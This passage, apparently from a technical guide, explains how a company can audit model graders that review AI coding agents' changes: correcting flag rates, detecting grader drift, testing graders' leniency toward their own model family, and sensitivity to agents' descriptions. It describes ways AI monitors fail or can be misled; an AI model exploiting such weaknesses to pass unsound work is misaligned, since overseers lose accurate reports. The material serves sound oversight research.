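A company can use the estimate to decide whether to keep testing. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated pairs of inspectors in 48 situations, varying the inspectors' skill and how hard the faults were to find. Of the six methods they compared, Chapman's was best for deciding whether to inspect again, and it did better than the usual practice of never reinspecting. If the company's rule was to stop once its teams had found 80% of the estimated failures, it would stop here, because the 32 failures found are 81% of the estimated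 39.4.

Stopping could be a mistake if some failures are much harder to find than others. Suppose there are 33 easy failures and 20 hard ones. Team A finds 22 easy and 2 hard ones, and team B finds 18 easy and 2 hard ones. They have 12 easy failures in common and no hard ones. These are the same counts as before, so the estimate is still 39.4, but the real total is 53, and neither team has found the other 21. The most serious failures may well be among the hard ones, since earlier rounds of testing will have removed the obvious ones.

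The estimate will also be too low if the teams use the same methods, because they will tend to find the same failures. It will be too high if they divide the work, because they will have few findings in common.

Someone also has to decide when two reports describe the same failure. If the company failed to recognise 3 of the 12 matches, its estimate of the failures both teams had missed would rise from about 7 to about 17. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, had the same problem using capture-recapture to count AI agents' actions from incomplete logs. With exact matching, the 95% interval contained the true count about 95% of the time. When Theodoro matched records by what the actions did, that rate fell to 89% in one setting and 40% in another, and the estimates showed no sign of the problem.

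The company can at least check its estimate later. If, within a year, people find 15 more failures that were already in the tested version, the estimate of 7 was too low, and the company should make its next two teams less alike.

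## Checking model graders

Red-teamers test a system occasionally, but a model grader judges every change, so a company can easily start treating its verdicts as a measurement of how much code is faulty. In the running example, 6% of the month's changes are faulty, but the grader flags 10%. A manager who used the grader's figure would overestimate how much of the agents' code is faulty.

### Correcting the totals

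The flagged changes are a mixture of catches and false alarms. If θ is the true share of faulty changes, H the grader's catch rate and F its false-alarm rate, the share it flags is:

p = Hθ + F(1 − θ)

Subtracting F from both sides gives p − F = (H − F)θ, so:

θ = (p − F) / (H − F)

For the grader, this is (0.10 − 0.071) / (0.55 − 0.071), or 6%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It has the same form as the earlier correction for faults that never surface.

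Uncorrected totals also understate changes in code quality. If faults fell by two-thirds, as in the earlier example of a human reviewer, the share flagged would fall by only about a fifth.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend the correction for model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026). They simulated a judge that accepted 90% of right answers and rejected 70% of wrong ones. The usual 95% confidence interval around its raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, while an interval around the corrected score did so about 95% of the time.

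The corrected interval is wider because H and F are themselves estimates, from cases with known answers. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

[p(1 − p) / n + (1 − θ)² × F(1 − F) / m₀ + θ² × H(1 − H) / m₁] / (H − F)²

Here n is the number of changes graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of known sound and known faulty changes. With 10,000 graded changes, 300 known sound changes and 100 known faulty changes, the standard error is 3.0 percentage points. The company could then say only that the fault rate is between 0% and 12%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, which is estimated from the 300 sound changes with a standard error of 1.5 points.

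If engineers instead checked 400 changes at random and ignored the grader, the standard error would be 1.2 points. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge beats plain human labelling for the same number of labels. Even in the best case, where half of the answers are right, the judge has to be about 85% accurate on both right and wrong answers. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, was good enough, though a judge did qualify on an easier benchmark. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that prediction-powered inference also has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the labelled cases are a random sample of the cases being graded.

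The correction's main advantage is that a company can keep using the same labels. It works as long as H and F stay the same, even if next month's agents write twice as many faulty changes. Lee and colleagues show that the alternatives, including prediction-powered inference, become biased if the labelled cases have a different fault rate from the new ones.

### When the correction misleads

Suppose the grader's false-alarm rate creeps up from 7.1% to 9%, perhaps because its provider has updated the model. The agents' code is the same as before, with 6% of changes faulty. The grader now flags 0.55 × 6% + 0.09 × 94%, or 11.8% of changes. The company still corrects with the old rate of 7.1% and gets:

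(0.118 − 0.071) / (0.55 − 0.071) = 9.7%

It would conclude that faults had risen by more than half. If the false-alarm rate had fallen to 4% instead, the estimate using the old correction would have been zero faults.

The size of these errors depends on H − F, which statisticians call Youden's J. The correction divides by J, so it magnifies any mistake in F. For the company's grader, J is 0.48, and each percentage point of unnoticed shift in the false-alarm rate moves the corrected fault rate by about two points. If J were 0.1, the same shift would move it by more than nine points. If J were zero, the grader would flag sound and faulty changes equally often, and no correction could recover the fault rate.

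Fiedler shows that using one correction for two models can reverse their ranking. Two model judges graded biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. One of the judges, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. With a shared correction, Gemma appeared to be 33 points worse (95% interval: 19 to 49 points worse). Correcting each model separately removed this confident mistake, but the interval then ran from 64 points worse to 53 points better.

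In mathematics, the judges were better and their J did not differ significantly between the two models. The models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. When two models are close in accuracy, finding no significant difference in J is therefore not enough to justify a shared correction.

Fiedler recommends reporting H, F and J with intervals for each model being compared, along with the difference in J. If J is low or differs between models, the report should make a weaker claim, because switching to the formula with the most favourable result doesn't solve the problem. Lee and colleagues recommend first labelling about ten cases of each kind, then using the remaining labels where they narrow the interval most. The company's best split would be about eight sound changes for every faulty one, but with 400 labels this only reduces the standard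 error from 3.0 points to 2.9.

### Twelve graders on the same essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) examines how much model graders differ in practice and how much they change. Twelve models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, three times each. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays that two trained people had marked. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data.

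On the exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe averaged 189 points below them, a spread of 219 points. On the English essays, the spread was 15–33% of the scale, compared with about 1% between the two trained markers.

A company that chose its grader by correlation with human scores would not notice these differences in severity, because a constant difference does not affect correlation. All 12 models had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56. Severity matters once there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on their human scores but failed on one severe model's scores. Adjusting that model's scores using 100 human-marked essays cut these wrongful fails to 10% of essays, but another 16% then passed when they should have failed.

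The audit also compared five pairs of older and newer models. Severity shifted significantly in all five:

| Older model | Newer model | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |

The two Sonnet updates moved scores in opposite directions, so a company can't predict the next shift from the last one. All the models ran on one hosting platform, and some of the change could have come from the platform's software rather than the models.

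Sunkavalli had predicted "silent drift", in which an update changes a grader's severity while its agreement with people stays the same. The data refuted this, because agreement also changed in four of the five comparisons. A company that tracked agreement would therefore have had some warning, but it would have needed more essays to detect a shift and would not have learned whether the grader had become harsher or more lenient.

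A simpler check is to have both versions score the same essays and compare the averages. With 20 essays, this would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift would take about 100 essays.

Twenty cases would be far too few for a grader that only approves or blocks, because a yes-or-no verdict contains much less information than a score out of 1,000. To detect a rise in the false-alarm rate from 7.1% to 9%, the company would need both versions to judge about 670 changes known to be sound, even if their verdicts differed on only 3% of them. Needing fewer cases is another reason to log the grader's suspicion score.

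Scoring an essay several times did not correct how harshly the models marked, because averaging repeated scores makes the result more stable but leaves the bias unchanged. Nine of the 12 models were consistent after one scoring and the other three after two, but the best model matched the first human marker's scores more closely than a second human marker did on only one of the four sets of English essays.

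These comparisons all use human marks, and nobody knows what the essays deserved. But the differences between models don't depend on those marks. The spread between models was still 219 points when measured against the average of the 12 models instead.

### Replacing the grader or the models it judges

A newer grader isn't necessarily a better one. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared four sizes of the Qwen3 model and four releases of MiniMax's M2 model on four sets of human-labelled answers. Only two of 18 upgrades improved accuracy significantly after Holm's correction, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next. None of the nine upgrades between MiniMax releases did. This doesn't contradict Sunkavalli's finding that updates change how severely a grader marks, because two graders can be equally accurate and still have very different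 thresholds.

The more accurate judges were less biased, but they still showed some bias. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, the smallest Qwen3 model changed 32% of its verdicts and MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7%. Asking the same model several times and taking a majority vote hardly helped. On one dataset, using five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because its votes nearly always shared the same errors.

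The largest reported improvements, up to 32 points in accuracy, appeared when two judges debated. But when the software could not read a judge's first verdict, it counted it as a vote for answer A without logging that it had done so, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the debate. A company's decision log should therefore include the grader's raw output and mark any verdict that the software filled in.

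A grader can also become less accurate without changing, if the models it judges change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick the correct one of two solutions to olympiad-style mathematics problems. Some judges learned from solutions by weaker models, which solved about 25% of the problems on the first attempt, and others from solutions by stronger models, which solved about 45%.

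In all nine combinations of base model and training method, a judge trained on weaker models' solutions was less accurate on stronger models' solutions, and retraining on the stronger models' solutions raised its accuracy there by up to 7.6 points. In eight of the nine, judges trained on the stronger models' solutions were less accurate on the weaker models' solutions, so judges seem to have trouble with any unfamiliar kind of solution, not just with the subtler mistakes of stronger models. Nearly all the judges also did worse on problems they had not seen in training.

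Singh and colleagues tested small judges trained for their study, and a large general-purpose grader may cope better. But the Rogan–Gladen correction requires a grader's H and F to stay the same when the coding agents change, and the result is a good reason not to assume that they will.

### Descriptions that make a grader suspicious

A grader's false-alarm rate can also depend on how an agent describes its work, as it did in Chen and colleagues' restaurant experiment. Each of the 19 recommendations had a correct and an incorrect version. The assistant gave either no account of its work, a short summary, a step-by-step walkthrough, or a walkthrough in which it also claimed to have double-checked the requirement most in question.

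A confident account made three of the five graders reject more good recommendations, rather than tricking them into approving bad ones. Qwen3-Next-80B wrongly rejected 58% of correct recommendations with no account and 96% with the longest account. The rates for two Claude Opus models rose less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, and these increases could be due to chance.

The false alarms were partly due to missing restaurant names in the customer reviews given to the graders. The graders' stated reason for about 60% of the false alarms was that the names were missing. When Chen and colleagues added the names, Qwen's false-alarm rate with the longest account fell from 96% to 65%. But false alarms still rose with the length of the account for the same three models. In some rejections, the graders counted a requirement as failed when no review confirmed it.

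Qwen's stated confidence did not help identify these mistakes. It averaged 94.4 out of 100 when the model wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

Chen and colleagues calculate that with equal numbers of good and bad recommendations, the detailed account would be worth including only if a miss did about 15 times the harm of a false alarm. But the graders always had a review on the screen that revealed the error, so catch rates were already close to 100%. If the errors had been harder to see, the account might have helped the graders find them or hidden them. The company can test its own grader by submitting the same changes with short and long descriptions.

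### Agreement with people and agreement with outcomes

Most validation of model graders measures agreement with human labels. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a typical example, uses 1,994 items that three people each labelled. It classifies many models as "human-like", meaning that they agree with these people about as well as the people agree with each other (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.80).

Measuring agreement with human reviewers is useful if the company only wants to replace them with something cheaper. But a grader that copied rater C from the earlier example would agree with C perfectly and still have C's poor d′ of 0.89.

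Auditors can do better with code than in most areas, because they can run it. In *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), panels of models accept a database query only if every model agrees, and the paper checks the panels' decisions against what the queries do when run.

Running code reveals only the faults that somebody thought to test for. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared automated tests with a stricter standard, whether a project's maintainers would merge the code. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, took AI-written fixes for 95 real problems in three open-source projects. Four maintainers of those projects reviewed 296 fixes, nearly all of which had passed the tests, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

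The maintainers would have merged only about half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. To measure that inconsistency, METR mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. On average, test scores were 24 percentage points higher than the adjusted acceptance rates.

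The adjustment is uncertain because the 68% rate comes from 47 fixes, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better. The models also had no chance to revise their work after feedback, although people usually do.

Some of the maintainers' objections were to bad style, while others were that a fix broke other code or didn't solve the problem. A company counting faults should record these reasons separately. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests can also be too strict, because those written for one particular fix can reject other valid ones. However, METR's maintainers checked 27 problems and found valid fixes among the failures for only one.

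#### Merges as outcomes

Public code repositories contain huge numbers of real merge decisions that could be used as outcomes, but projects can differ in how carefully they review a change before merging it. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) found that projects had merged 71.5% of 33,596 changes proposed by five coding agents, from 43.0% for GitHub's Copilot to 82.6% for OpenAI's Codex. The typical decision took less than an hour for Codex's changes and 13 hours for Copilot's.

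Comparing merge rates across projects can give the opposite result from comparing them within a project. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) found that, across projects, changes by agents whose involvement was not disclosed were merged 8.5 percentage points more often than changes by people, but 4.0 points less often within the same project. The agents must have been working more in projects that accept most changes.

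A rejection is also weak evidence that a change was faulty. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), projects accepted 83.8% of agents' changes and 91.0% of people's, but most rejections were for reasons related to the project, such as another developer having already made the same change.

The most serious problem for an audit is that model graders may have influenced the merge. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), AI agents were the only recorded reviewers for 57.6% of the agent-written changes that were reviewed. If the company's grader and the project's reviewer use similar models, a merge may only reflect a mistake that both made.

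Events after the merge are better evidence. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) measures how often agents' changes need a follow-up fix, compared with people's changes under the same conditions. It cites a study by Rahman and Shihab, which found that developers edit agents' code less often than human code, but that a larger share of those edits are corrections. An auditor who counted every later edit as a fault would make agents look better than one who counted only corrections. The company should count reverts and fixes within its 90-day window, then link each one to the grader's original verdict.

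### Favour towards a grader's own family

A grader may be more lenient with code written by its own model, or by another model from the same company. Researchers call this self-preference or family preference. A difference in scores alone can't establish it, because the code itself may differ in quality.

Researchers have tried several ways to separate a grader's bias toward its own answers from real differences in quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with trusted scores for the same answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses a regression that holds quality constant. It found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, that two weaker Claude models hardly did, and that Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. Because the bias varies between models, the company has to test its own grader instead of relying on a general figure.

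*CAREBench* (2026), which tests models' responses on child safety, uses a regression much like the one for umpires:

log-odds of "unacceptable" = judge + responding model + β × same family

The first two terms account for differences in how strict the judges are and how often the models respond badly. The estimate of β was negative, so judges were somewhat less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from a model in their own family.

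*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than other judges ranked them. This was true even of Qwen, whose answers were ranked first less than 1% of the time, so counting how often each judge picked itself as the winner could easily have missed its bias. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so blinding is a much weaker remedy for a model grader than for a person who knows the outcome.

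A grader that seems to favour its own answers may just lack skill: if it can't solve a problem, it may accept its own wrong answer for the same reason it gave that answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures only how much more a grader favours its own wrong answer than an equally capable model's wrong answer to the same question. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) looks at familiarity by measuring how much of a grader's preference for its own model family disappears after controlling for how predictable the grader finds each response.

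The company can combine these ideas with known outcomes. Its grader catches 55% of faulty changes both from agents built on its own model and from other agents, but equal rates can hide favoritism. Suppose an equally capable grader from another company catches 67% of the first group's faults and 55% of the second's. The first group's faults must then be easier to find, at least for an outsider, and the company's grader catches 12 percentage points fewer of them than the other grader does.

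If the company had trusted answers for all 600 of a month's faulty changes, and the two graders disagreed on a fifth of them, it would usually detect a gap of 11 points or more. It still would not know whether the grader was lenient towards familiar code or had the same blind spots as the model that wrote it. The second grader could also be unusually good at finding that model's mistakes, so a third grader from another company would be a useful check. But the practical remedy for both leniency and blind spots is to have a different family of models review the code.

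### A checking procedure

1. Add the software settings and the grader's raw outputs to the decision log. If the provider can change the model without notice, treat each month as a new version until a repeated test shows otherwise.
2. Collect changes with trusted answers, including a random sample of blocked ones, and weight every case by its inclusion probability.
3. Calculate H, F and J with intervals, separately for each model that writes code. Include projects that the grader has not seen before.
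4. Submit some of the same changes again with longer descriptions, reworded instructions and, if the grader compares two versions, the opposite order. Count how many verdicts change, and whether they change towards blocking or approving.
5. Have graders from at least two other companies judge the known faulty and sound changes, and test for favour towards the grader's own family.
6. If engineers can check a fresh random sample each month, estimate the fault rate from that sample, using the grader's verdicts only to make the estimate more precise. If they can't, use the Rogan–Gladen correction and publish the raw rate, the corrected rate and its interval together.
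7. Before replacing the grader, run the old and new versions on the same trusted cases and calculate H and F again. When new coding agents arrive, collect trusted answers for their changes too, because the old cases can't show how the grader handles code it has never judged.

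## Detecting drift and deciding how often to audit

Suppose the company's model grader blocked 10% of changes in March and 11.8% in June. Several things could have moved the figure:

- The overseer may have changed, as model graders often do when a provider releases a new version.
- The cases may have changed, because the company gave its agents harder tasks.
- The system under review may have changed, so that the agents now write worse code.
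- The mix of raters may have changed, if several graders or people share the work and a stricter one now does more of it.
- The definition of truth may have changed, as baseball's did with its new strike zone, and the grader's instructions with it.

Each cause needs a different response. If the company replaced its coding agents when only the grader had changed, it would lose good agents without fixing the problem.

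### Telling the causes apart

An anchor set shows whether the grader's judgments have drifted. The company collects, say, 700 sound and 100 faulty changes with trusted answers, and has the current grader judge them again at intervals. The changes stay the same, so if the grader used to block 7.1% of the sound ones and now blocks 9%, its judgments have drifted. tianpan.co's *The Eval Harness Whose Judge Model Was Upgraded Silently* (2026), a practitioner's guide, recommends choosing anchors from the whole range of scores, including some close to the pass mark, where a small shift changes verdicts first. It also recommends keeping the set private, because anchors stop working once they leak into a model's training data.

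Re-judging old cases takes less work because it needs no trusted answers. The company has June's grader judge a sample of March's code changes, using the exact copies in the decision log. If the grader now blocks 11.8% of them, the grader has changed. If it still blocks 10%, June's code changes must be different. A sample of about 720 is enough to distinguish these two results if the old and new verdicts differ on 3% of the sample. To find out whether the tasks got harder or the agents got worse, the company can give June's agents some of March's tasks and have one grader judge both the old and new code.

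When several people share the rating, the company needs to have two raters score the same part of every batch and keep at least one rater from each batch to the next. It can then adjust for differences in how strict the raters are before comparing batches.

All of these checks can fail. People may remember an old case or know how it turned out. Anchors can miss drift that affects only other kinds of cases. *When Rubrics Backfire* describes natural-looking edits to model judges' instructions that passed standard validation but reduced accuracy by up to 27.9% on the cases the judges were meant for. Anchors can also go out of date. If the company raises its coding standards, a grader that follows the new standards will disagree with the old answers. Anchors shown to people only at the start of the day would miss drift later in the day. The radiologists in the workshop that Mou and colleagues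 cite, for example, made more false alarms late in the morning.

Overlapping raters don't help if they all drift together, because the overlap shows only how strict they are relative to each other. Anchors can reveal shared drift, as long as the company mixes them unmarked into the raters' ordinary work.

### An improvement hidden by a new reviewer

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, three reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, using a checklist of nine areas such as delays, audio quality and conversation structure. Reviewer A scored part of every batch. Reviewer B joined in late May and then scored about half of each batch.

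On the same batches, B's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations below A's. A recording's batch explained only 1.4% of the variation in scores, while its batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%. The firm's raw average therefore mixed two changes:

change in average score = change in the agent + change in B's share × B's severity

By the 10 August batch, B was scoring 43% of the recordings, which lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79, or 0.34 standard deviations. The agent had improved by 0.48 since early May, but the raw average had risen by only 0.13. Over the whole period, the raw trend was almost exactly flat, while the adjusted scores rose by 0.53.

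B's strictness relative to A varied across the checklist, so a single correction would not have been enough. B was 1.40 standard deviations harsher than A on delays, agreed with A about whether the video froze, and flagged fewer critical failures. Reviewers seem to differ most when judging matters of degree. Zhang and Esposito therefore recommend estimating severity separately for each part of a checklist.

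A's scores alone show a similar trend, so the improvement doesn't depend on the correction. But A and B could both have become more lenient over the summer, and the overlap can't rule that out. They could have tested for this by re-scoring some of March's recordings in August. The mix of candidates also changed. Software jobs rose from 17% to 27% of interviews between March and May, and fewer applicants came through referrals after June.

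Support tickets provided an outside check. Complaints about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to complaints about technical issues. The number of interview complaints stayed roughly level while the number of interviews about doubled. Most people who have a bad interview probably don't file a ticket, and the new applicants may have been more or less inclined to complain. The tickets are good evidence that the agent improved, but not of how much it improved or whether the audits caused the improvement.

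The checklist also missed a drop in one reviewer's overall rating of a version of the agent that the firm was testing before release. The rating fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while the nine checklist scores barely moved. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) warns more generally that a measure chosen in advance may have little or no power to detect other kinds of change. A form should therefore leave room for an overall judgment.

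### How long an audit stays useful

An audit's result becomes less reliable as the system changes. Zhang and Esposito model the agent's quality as moving by a random amount each week, with variance q. If P is the variance of the estimate just after an audit, the variance s weeks later is P + qs. The result is out of date when this reaches D², where D is the size of a change that the firm would care about:

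s = (D² − P) / q

The largest change at any release was 0.20 standard deviations, so D² is 0.04. P was about 0.003. Weekly movement that the firm's release records did not explain had a standard deviation of 0.086, so q is 0.0074. The result is (0.04 − 0.003) / 0.0074, or about five weeks.

The estimate is very imprecise because it rests on only fourteen batches, and its 95% interval runs from one week to 21. Most of the unexplained movement was a single jump in late May, seven weeks after the last release. Without that jump, the data are consistent with no drift between releases. The firm can't use a five-week rule to predict the next jump, but it has learned that the agent can change substantially when the firm's records show no release.

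The best interval between audits also depends on cost. Let c be the cost of one audit, h the number of weeks between audits, and κ (kappa) the weekly cost of each unit of variance in the firm's estimate. The variance from drift grows from zero to qh before the next audit, so it averages qh / 2:

average weekly cost = c / h + κqh / 2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest when:

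h* = √(2c / κq)

The firm paid its reviewers $7,806 a month, or about $3,600 for each fortnightly batch. Zhang and Esposito had no figure for κ. Suppose that misjudging the agent by half a standard deviation costs the firm $15,000 a week. Half squared is 0.25, so κ is $60,000, and:

h* = √(2 × 3,600 / (60,000 × 0.0074)) = √16.2 = 4.0 weeks

The best time between audits ranges from about two to eight weeks over the 95% interval for the drift rate. It is proportional to the square root of the cost of a check, so a check that gave the same information at a hundredth of the cost would be worth running ten times as often.

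The formula assumes gradual drift, a loss that grows with the square of the error, and audits large enough that their sampling error is small compared with the drift between audits. It also assumes the firm acts on what it finds, since an audit that changes no decision has no value. micro1 received findings about every two weeks but changed the live agent only three times in five months, so more frequent audits might have achieved little.

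### Control charts and repeated tests

Factories have long used control charts to watch for drift between full audits. The simplest kind plots a measurement over time and raises an alarm when the measurement is more than three standard deviations from its usual level. The company's grader judges about 333 changes a day and usually blocks 10% of them, and this daily rate has a standard deviation of 1.64 percentage points. The alarm limits are therefore 5.1% and 14.9%.

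Even if nothing changes, a chart like this gives a false alarm about once in 370 readings, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*. That is about once a year for one daily chart, but about once every 19 days for a company with 20 of them. False alarms are more common if cases are clustered and the chart doesn't account for it. With the earlier design effect of 1.95, a daily chart would then give a false alarm about once a month.

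The simple chart is slow to detect small shifts. If the block rate rose to 11.8%, the daily figure would cross the upper limit on only about 4% of days, so an alarm would take 26 days on average. A cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) is faster because it adds up small excesses:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + today's block rate − 10.9)

The 10.9 is halfway between the usual rate and the rate the company wants to detect. At 11.8%, the total grows by about 0.9 points a day, so it would reach an alarm limit of 8.2 points, or five daily standard deviations, in about nine days. False alarms would be at least as rare as on the simple chart.

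A lower limit would detect changes faster but cause more false alarms. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this trade-off and notes that a fixed baseline may not suit agents that learn or drift. If the company deliberately gives its agents harder work, it should expect a new block rate and restart the chart.

Repeating an ordinary significance test is a poor substitute for a control chart because the chance of a false alarm grows with each test, as it does with multiple comparisons. If there is no drift, twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a common practice in which a team compares a model judge's recent scores with human labels and repeats the test after every new score. In simulations without drift, this practice gave false alarms 75% of the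 time on one dataset and 67% on another.

### Tests that allow constant checking

An anytime-valid test limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm, however often the company looks. One way to build such a test is to bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The company starts with an imaginary $1 and repeatedly draws a known sound change from its anchor set, on which the grader originally blocked 7.1%. After each verdict, it multiplies its money by:

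1 + λ(x − 0.071)

Here x is 1 if the grader blocks the change and 0 if it approves it, and λ is the size of the bet, which the company must choose before seeing the verdict. With λ at 1, a block multiplies the money by 1.929 and an approval multiplies it by 0.929. If the grader has not moved, these bets are fair:

0.071 × 1.929 + 0.929 × 0.929 = 1

Someone who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, a result called Ville's inequality. The company can therefore check its money after every verdict and raise an alarm at $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole test.

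If the false-alarm rate jumped to 15%, the money would typically reach $20 after about 83 verdicts. A rise to 9% is much harder to detect. A bet of 1 would lose money on average, and even the best bet, about 0.29, would need about 1,200 verdicts. A single planned comparison of two versions would need only about 670. In practice, software adjusts the bet, λ, based on earlier verdicts.

The same idea works for outcomes that arrive late. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) cites work by Podkopaev and Ramdas on tracking a deployed model's risk with delayed labels. The company could update such a test each day as more changes reach the end of their 90-day window.

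### System drift or judge drift

Li combined a betting test with an anchor set of 200 human-labeled examples to find out whether a fall in scores came from the AI system or from the model judging it. A cheap judge scored every response, and a stronger judge scored about 30% of them. One test checked for a fall in quality. After every five responses, the stronger judge also re-scored one anchor, and a separate test checked whether the gap between its scores and the human labels had changed.

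Li's rule was to attribute a change to the system if only the quality test gave an alarm, and to the judge if the anchor test gave an alarm first or within 300 responses of the quality alarm. Each simulation had 1,200 responses, with any change introduced after the first 300.

Li tried two real changes to the judge:

| Change to the judge | Ratings of assistant responses | Ratings of summaries |
|---|---|---|
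| New model version, more lenient | Detected in 60 of 60 runs | Detected in 50 of 60 runs |
| Stricter instructions | Attributed to the judge in 110 of 120 runs | Attributed to the judge in 120 of 120 runs |

The method never attributed the effect of the new judge version to the system, but the quality test detected only falling scores, so a more lenient judge was unlikely to trigger it. The stricter instructions are a better test because they lowered the scores and made the system seem worse. In half of those runs the system had also become worse, but the rule still attributed the change to the judge alone. A company that gets this result should fix the judge and then check the system again.

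Without drift, the method wrongly reported a change in the judge in 2 of 60 runs on each dataset. Li also tried a traditional change detector, calibrated to limit false alarms. It detected the new version in only 8% of runs with assistant responses and 40% with summaries.

The anchor test has to detect a change in the judge before that change sets off the quality alarm. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring every 20 responses, the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs where an artificial shift had affected only the judge. The version with 200 anchors cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score everything. It also pooled all topics, so it could miss a change in the judge that affected only one topic, such as database code.

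### Choosing cases for people to check

After an alarm, the company needs people to measure how much has changed. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, developed a method that chooses which cases people should label as the audit proceeds. It uses model judges' scores and the labels collected so far to predict how uncertain the human label is for each new case, and sends uncertain cases to people more often. Every case keeps some chance of selection, and the method weights the labels to account for the differing chances. It also updates a confidence interval that remains valid at all times, so the company can stop collecting labels when the interval is narrow enough.

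Gao and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena by estimating how often a DeepSeek model agreed with people's preferences. The method needed about 870 human labels to produce a 95% interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best rival method. With a true agreement rate of about 62%, an ordinary random sample would need only about 360 labels for an interval of the same width, but the company would have to fix the sample size in advance and look at the results only once. The method needs more labels because it lets the company stop at any time.

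In Gao and colleagues' simulations, sending people the cases on which model judges disagreed worked markedly worse than sending them cases chosen at random. Judges can disagree about a case that people find easy, or make the same mistake on a hard one.

The method assumes that human labels contain no errors and that nothing drifts while people collect them. It is therefore suited to measuring performance during a stable period, and the company should start a new estimate after a known change.

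### The cost of waiting for outcomes

Suppose the fault rate among approved changes rises from 3% to 4%. With 9,000 approvals a month, one month's outcomes would reveal the rise about 95% of the time. But the last of those outcomes arrives 90 days after the month ends. By then the company has approved another 27,000 changes, and over the four months it has approved about 360 more faulty changes than it would have at the old rate.

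The company can shorten the delay by counting faults early. If half of the faults surface within 30 days, the 30-day fault rate would rise from 1.5% to 2%. Comparing it with the 30-day rate for earlier months would detect the rise two months sooner about 73% of the time, and could prevent about 180 of the extra faults. The comparison works only if faults still take as long to surface as before. Having engineers check approved changes immediately would be faster still, but they would need to check about 2,500 changes, even if the company knew the old rate exactly.

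Cheaper signals can give an earlier warning, depending on what went wrong. Each of these three changes would raise the fault rate to about 4%:

| What changed | Catch rate on faulty anchors | Block rate | Earliest good evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader catches 40% of faults instead of 55% | Falls to 40% | Falls to 9.1% | Anchors, within a day |
| Agents write 800 faulty changes a month instead of 600 | Stays at 55% | Rises to 11.0% | Block rate, within about a month |
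| Agents write 97 more faulty changes a month, which look sound to the grader | Stays at 55% | Stays at 10.0% | Outcomes |

About 60 faulty anchors would usually be enough to detect the first change if the grader changed its verdict on a fifth of them. No amount of anchor testing or charting would reveal the last change. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, found the same limit with about 590,000 payment transactions and simulated delays of 30 to 180 days. Fast signals detected every change that Solozobov made to the transactions' visible features, but they missed changes that left those features the same and altered which transactions were fraudulent.

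The company should therefore use fast signals to decide when to investigate, but should not assume that all is well when there is no alarm. A reasonable schedule would be to chart the block rate daily, and to re-judge the anchors every week and whenever the grader's model or instructions change. If either measure triggers an alarm, engineers should do their next check sooner. Even without an alarm, the company should have engineers review a small random sample every month, and should count faults at 30 and 90 days.

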